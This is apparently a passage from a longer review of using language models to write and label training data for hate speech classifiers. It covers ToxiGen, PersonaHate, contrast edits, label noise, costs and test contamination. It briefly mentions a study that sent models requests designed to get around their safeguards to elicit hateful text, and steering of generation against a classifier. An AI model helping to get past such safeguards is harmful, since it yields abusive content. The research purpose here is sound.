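In the English project, each text cost roughly £1 to £2 in annotators' wages. A language model can write one for a fraction of a penny, and people don't have to think up hateful content. Language models can also do the classifying, and the best ones now score higher on the English project's texts than a classifier trained on those texts. Human writers could therefore become unnecessary, either because machines might write equally good training examples or because current models might no longer need any.

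### ToxiGen

In *TOXIGEN* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, aiming for equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. They first gathered harmless sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums. They gave GPT-3 five of these sentences at a time, and it continued the list with a new one of the same kind. About 98% of the results contain no swear words or slurs, so keyword searches tend to miss them.

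For about 5% of its statements, ToxiGen also used an existing classifier's scores to steer GPT-3. When the examples in the prompt were hateful, GPT-3 was steered toward wording that the classifier scored as harmless, and when they were harmless, toward wording it scored as hateful. This is adversarial collection with a machine as the writer, except that no person states the correct label. Each sentence takes its label from the examples in its prompt, so one that GPT-3 wrote after five hateful examples counts as hateful.

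That assumption often fails. Crowdworkers rated 8,960 of the statements. Of those generated from hateful examples, they judged only 58% of the unsteered statements and 67% of the steered ones to be toxic. Statements from harmless examples were more reliable, with 90% of the unsteered and 93% of the steered ones judged non-toxic. At those rates, about a quarter of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong or doubtful.

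Steering can make this worse. In a smaller experiment, the team generated one statement with steering and one without from each of 62 hateful prompts. Crowdworkers judged 68% of the unsteered statements toxic and 40% of the steered ones. A classifier's score falls both when a hateful statement becomes subtler and when it becomes harmless, and the system could not distinguish the two. The larger check had the opposite result, but its steered and unsteered statements came from different prompts.

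Despite the noisy labels, training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers. The table shows each classifier's AUC before and after training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test texts | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (Social Bias Frames) | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Tweets (Implicit Hate Corpus) | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| English project's adversarial texts | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
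| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |

Both classifiers did improve on human-written texts, but much less than on ToxiGen's own test set. On the English project's texts, RoBERTa ended up barely better than chance. Both classifiers also started from very low scores, and the experiment didn't compare them with classifiers trained on the same number of human-written texts.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also compared training on steered statements with training on the same number of unsteered ones. AUC averaged 0.61 for both across the two classifiers and three human-written test sets. Writing against a classifier gave no overall advantage here, though the steered statements fooled HateBERT more often.

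### Edits that don't change the label

Contrast pairs are harder for a model to write, because each edit has to reverse the correct label while changing little else. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) took human-written pairs from the English project and from the study of sexist texts. They had three models edit the same originals: ChatGPT, an open model called Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of the older GPT-2 trained to make small changes.

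Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without looking at the originals. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of its edits of sexist texts and 42% of its hate speech edits. The two smaller models failed about four times in five. For example, Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype.

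ChatGPT may have done worse on hate speech than on sexism because nearly half of the hate speech edits had to make harmless texts hateful, which OpenAI trained it to avoid. The sexism edits only had to make sexist texts harmless. ChatGPT still returned an edit for nearly 99% of the harmless originals in the hate speech task, but those edits may not all have been hateful.

The researchers trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data from each source and tested them on HateCheck and several datasets not used for training. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result, ChatGPT's edits came a close second, and the other two models' edits were well behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

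This comparison favours the human edits, because people had already checked their labels. Sen and colleagues left the machine edits unchecked and assumed that each one had reversed the label, because they wanted to know what a fully automatic process would achieve. ChatGPT's edits nearly matched the human ones even though around two-fifths of their hate speech labels were wrong, so its valid edits may be about as useful as a person's. However, ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier for classifiers to learn than the human ones, and the researchers suspect that easy examples help a classifier less with texts from other sources.

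### PersonaHate

Zhang and colleagues compared the English project's classifier with others as part of a larger study, in which they built their own machine-generated training set. A model tends to write similar texts when given the same request thousands of times, so they asked for texts in the voices of 2,285 characters. They drew 1,000 of these from a general collection of invented people. GPT-4o inferred the other 1,285 from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and the team chose characters that differed as much as possible from one another.

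Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character expressed a positive or negative view of each of 34 groups. The team removed refusals by searching first for typical phrases, then for disclaimers and for texts about hate speech that were not written in character. This left 791,283 texts. The share of usable answers ranged from 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B.

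Six models labelled every text, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of them labelled it hateful. Only 13.9% of the texts met that standard, even though half of the requests were for negative views. The training set contained up to 1,000 hateful texts about each group and an equal number of harmless ones, 67,452 in total.

The five small open models wrote about 95% of the hateful texts in the full collection, because the three commercial models mostly refused or wrote something mild. The commercial models still wrote 23% of the harmless texts. If the training set has a similar imbalance, a classifier could learn to treat a commercial model's style as a sign that a text is harmless, much as older classifiers learned to treat football as a sign of sexism.

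The table shows how further training on PersonaHate affected four existing classifiers. The scores are F1 for the hateful class, out of 100. The machine-generated test is HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts by six older models. The last column averages the scores on HateXplain, the Davidson tweets and the Measuring Hate Speech comments.

| Classifier | Machine-generated test | Human-written tests |
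|---|---|---|
| English project's classifier | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Trained on 13 datasets of tweets | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Detoxify, BERT version | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify, RoBERTa version | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |

(Detoxify is a public classifier for toxic comments.)

Zhang and colleagues report that every classifier improved significantly on average across the four test sets, but most of the improvement comes from the machine-generated set. On the three sets written by people, the English project's classifier gained nothing overall, because losses on two of them cancelled its gain on the Measuring Hate Speech comments.

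PersonaHate worked much better for models with no earlier training in hate speech detection. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.2 to 75.9 on the same three human-written sets. A RoBERTa model trained only on PersonaHate averaged 68.3 on HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech comments, the two human-written sets that the English project's classifier had not trained on. That classifier, also a RoBERTa model, averaged 69.6 on those two sets after training on nearly half a million scraped texts and four rounds of adversarial writing. The comparison slightly favours PersonaHate, because Zhang and colleagues chose its four-vote rule by testing it on HateXplain. Still, a team with no labelled data could come close to that classifier's performance on ordinary posts using only machine-generated texts. Zhang and colleagues did not test their models on the English project's texts or HateCheck, so it is unclear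 how well they would handle the cases that adversarial writers target.

### Cheap texts, expensive labels

Generating all the PersonaHate texts cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours on a graphics processor. If the processor cost $3 an hour, that is about a third of a cent for each text in the training set, hundreds of times less than the English project's wages. This leaves out the fees for having six models label 791,283 texts, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, but labelling would have to cost many times more than generation to close the gap.

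Hateful text from language models is cheap, but the supply is less certain because newer commercial models refuse to write it. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study that produced HateBenchSet, sending each of nine models 1,836 requests, some of them designed to get around safeguards. GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful texts in the original study but none in the repeat. Two newer OpenAI models also wrote none, while a small open model from the French company Mistral wrote 1,253. A team that wants hateful examples may therefore have to rely on small or old models. It could still use the best models to write harmless texts that resemble hate, which older classifiers often got wrong.

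Machine-generated texts also tend to be repetitive. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had several open models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones and compared the results with toxic sentences written by people. The human texts contained 390 different insults and the machine-generated sets between 293 and 386, but the difference in repetition was larger. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human texts appeared 6,080 times.

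The researchers used the texts to train models that rewrite rude sentences politely. The model trained on human texts scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, meaning and fluency, while those trained on machine versions of the same neutral sentences scored between 0.428 and 0.459. Rewriting is a different task from classification, but a classifier trained on examples that repeat the same few insults would presumably also learn less about other insults.

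Using more models as writers seems to help. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight models instead of one raised average F1 by about 4 points. Requests that included an invented character also produced more varied texts than direct requests. But they measured variety against other machine-generated texts, so it remains unknown whether 2,285 invented characters produce more varied texts than 20 real annotators.

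The labels are the weakest part of the process. Three people labelled the same 400 PersonaHate texts, and their majority verdict matched the models' label for 87% of them. The match was 98% on the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but only about 61% on the other 119. The sample deliberately included many borderline texts, so the error rate in the whole dataset is probably lower. But the four-vote rule counted 87,602 texts, or 11% of the total, as harmless even though they had received two or three votes for "hateful".

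A language model can still misjudge hate speech. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label HateBenchSet, which people had already labeled, and its labels matched the human ones for 86% of the texts. It labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful ones as harmless. Its F1 for hateful texts was 0.96 for those about Christians, but only 0.75 for those about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. A classifier trained on such labels would probably have the same weaknesses. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that machine-generated data can amplify a model's biases and calls for careful checks before training on it.

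Realism is hard to judge from the published tests. For ToxiGen, a majority of raters took 90.5% of 792 machine-generated statements for human writing, but the test included no human-written statements, so raters who guessed "human" by default would have produced a similar result. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by mixing their machine-generated texts with real posts from HateXplain. Annotators took 59% of the machine-generated texts and 77.5% of the real posts for human writing, so they could tell the two apart, but not reliably. A text can also pass as human and still be unlike the posts on a real site, where people reply to one another and leave much of what they mean unsaid.

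### People checking machine drafts

Language models write quickly but label poorly, so a person could check each draft. If 58% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits are valid, a checker has to read about 1.7 drafts for each usable one. At 20 seconds per draft, that is about 35 seconds per usable edit, probably less than it takes to write a good edit and have a colleague check it. The checker could also fix some of the invalid drafts by changing a word or correcting the label. Sen and colleagues similarly recommend that people vet the labels.

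Parts of this scheme have already worked. The German annotators checked machine-translated texts instead of writing their own. Crowdworkers who received a model's suggested questions fooled the target model more often, though training on their questions gave slightly worse results on data from other sources. The ToxiGen team used people at the start of the process, to read GPT-3's early output and pick the best sentences as new examples. This takes far less labour than checking every text, but it can't catch errors in the final dataset.

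People and machines can also share the labelling of real posts. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reports training a small Llama model on human labels, on language models' labels for web texts, or on both. Training on both gave the best macro F1 on four of five test sets. On HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants, it scored 66.2 out of 100, compared with 51.5 for human labels alone.

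None of these studies compared human-checked machine drafts with fully human writing at the same total cost, which is the comparison a team with a fixed budget needs. They also didn't measure the strain on the checkers. Checkers don't have to invent hate speech, but someone who checks a hundred drafts an hour may read far more of it than a writer does.

### GPT-4 and the German texts

Language models may also reduce the need for new training examples if they can classify hate speech well without them. For their 2024 paper, Goldzycher and colleagues tested several language models and two commercial moderation services on the German project's 1,646 test texts. They ran each language model with and without five labelled examples in its instructions, and the table gives the better result.

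| System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.833 |
| German project's model, after all four rounds | 0.822 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.790 |
| LeoLM 70B, an open German model | 0.762 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.695 |
| German project's model, before the first round | 0.623 |
| Perspective | 0.610 |

The gap between GPT-4 and the project's own model is too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. The project's model, which has 335 million parameters, matched the best language model of the time after training on about 7,700 new texts. The two moderation services did much worse, although nobody had written or selected the texts to fool them.

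The two services and the language models made different kinds of errors. Both services mislabelled 315 of the texts, two-thirds of them from the round of translated English examples. Most of these were hateful texts that the services missed, and many used a coded or respelled name for a group. The language models all failed on only 30 texts, however the researchers prompted them. All 30 were harmless, and many challenged hate or reported on hate crimes. BERT classifiers and Perspective had wrongly flagged the same kinds of text in the first HateCheck tests.

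### Current models on the English texts

In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues published scores for much newer models on 4,120 test texts from the English project. The models received the project's definition of hate speech but no training on its texts. The table shows some of the results and, for paid models, the price of classifying 1,000 HateCheck cases.

| Model | English project's texts, macro F1 | HateCheck, macro F1 | Price per 1,000 texts |
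|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.976 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.974 | $0.12 |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.960 | $0.03 |
| CoPE, an open moderation model | 0.826 | 0.936 | – |
| DistilBERT, trained on the project's texts | 0.803 | 0.845 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 0.674 | 0.782 | – |

(Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers.)

In 2020, annotators had to write examples for months to get a classifier to this level. Now a team can use a better one for about a dollar per thousand texts, or one slightly better than DistilBERT for three cents. Small general models are still well behind, so performance depends heavily on which model a team can afford to run.

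GPT-6 Sol still misclassified roughly one text in ten, and some of those errors may be due to the labels. Trained annotators often disagreed about the harder texts in the last two rounds, so the model's score of 0.897 may be close to the highest possible with these labels.

However, annotators wrote these texts to fool a RoBERTa model from 2020. The scores show that current models can handle the tricks that worked on that model. The scores don't measure how often the same annotators would fool GPT-6 Sol if they could watch its answers and adjust. In Dinan and colleagues' project, people kept finding new ways past each retrained classifier, though less and less often.

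Current models clearly still misjudge posts that are offensive but not hateful. HateXplain labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and GPT-6 Sol classified 42% of the offensive ones as hateful. Its macro F1 over the three labels was 0.604, compared with 0.639 for a simple statistical model that counts words and letter sequences and was trained on HateXplain's labels. The boundary between offence and hate is partly a convention specific to each dataset, and labelled examples seem to convey it better than a written definition does.

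Training still helps small language models more generally. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters classified hate speech clearly better after training on labelled datasets than with instructions alone. It usually also did better on a dataset left out of the training. Adding a few examples to the instructions did not have the same effect. Human-written texts may therefore remain useful as training data even if the classifier is a language model, particularly for a team that can't afford to send every post to the largest models.

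### Have the models already seen the tests?

HateCheck and the English project's texts have been on the web, with their labels, for more than five years. Companies train language models on vast amounts of web text, so a recent model's training data may include these texts and labels. A high score could then come partly from memorization. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, and Paschalides and colleagues say they can't rule out such overlap for any of the four datasets they used.

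In 2023, Sen and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT had seen older test datasets during training. It often beat their trained classifiers on older datasets, and did especially well on HateCheck, but it did worse than the classifiers on a sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch. The newer dataset may differ in other ways, such as its definition of sexism, so these results don't prove that ChatGPT had seen the older ones.

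Some evidence suggests that memorisation isn't the main reason for today's high scores on HateCheck. HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech comments have also been public for years, yet GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.776 and 0.682 on them. If models were recalling the labels of public datasets, those scores should be high too. And a model that had memorised HateCheck would not keep mislabelling cases that quote hate to challenge it, as MiniMax M3.1 Flash did in Wang and Song's test. A model could still have learned from HateCheck's sentences without memorising them, because the suite repeats a limited number of templates, and papers and websites explain what each one tests.

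The German texts were new when Goldzycher and colleagues tested GPT-4 on them, which makes that result more trustworthy. But more than a third are translations of the English project's texts, which had been public since 2021, and a model trained on the English versions might recognise the German ones.

A different kind of leak affects classifiers that researchers train themselves. The English dataset comes with an official split into training and test texts, but Paschalides and colleagues found that many contrast pairs have one text in each part. They removed 14.7% of the training texts because these were copies or edited versions of test texts. A study that uses the official split without this step tests its classifier partly on slight variations of sentences it was trained on.

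### What is left for people to write

New slang is the clearest case. A language model learns from text written before its training ended, so it has little information to help it when a community starts using an ordinary word as an insult the following month. In less common languages, models have the same problem with older slang because their training data contains so little of it. Becker and colleagues cite persistent failures on slang and implicit hate in SEA-HateCheck, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages.

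The people who supply such examples need to know the community involved. One ToxiGen statement expressed warm thanks to a misogynist online movement, identified only by its acronym. The annotators rated it harmless, probably because they had never heard of the movement.

Once somebody has spotted a new target or theme, language models can quickly write examples. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on six newer topics, including mask-wearing and the war in Ukraine, and used them to retrain three models. On a test set about those topics, F1 rose from 63.2 to 69.9 for the English project's classifier and from 61.0 to 76.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without such training, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.9 on anti-Asian hate but 29.8 on hate about masks. Part of that gap is probably due to definitions, since most rules don't treat people who wear masks as a protected group. The researchers already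 had a list of topics, whereas a moderation team would first need people to notice them.

Local context matters for similar reasons. In the German project, annotators kept some English slurs that the translation software had seemingly failed to translate, because German speakers use those words too. A model might well know this about German, but it is much less likely to know such things about a small language or a single city.

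Disputed cases also need people to decide what the rule is. The German team's guidelines didn't specify which migrants to protect, so the team had to make a rule and recheck the texts it had already collected. When six models split three to three on a text, the cause may be a similar gap in the rules, but PersonaHate's process simply labels the text "harmless".

Finally, people can write tests that no model has seen. Tonneau and colleagues instead tested GPT-5.1 on newly labelled real tweets. These date from 2022, so they can't include anything people have come up with since, and rare kinds of hate hardly appear in them. Machine-generated tests are cheap to produce, but they contain only what some model can already write, and their labels still need checking.

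At the English project's estimated wages, 1,000 new texts would cost between about £900 and £2,200. If a model labels around 90% of them correctly, a test of that size measures its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. The team would have to keep the texts off the web, but testing a commercial model would still mean sending every text to the company that makes it. To track progress over several years, the team would need to write new texts regularly.
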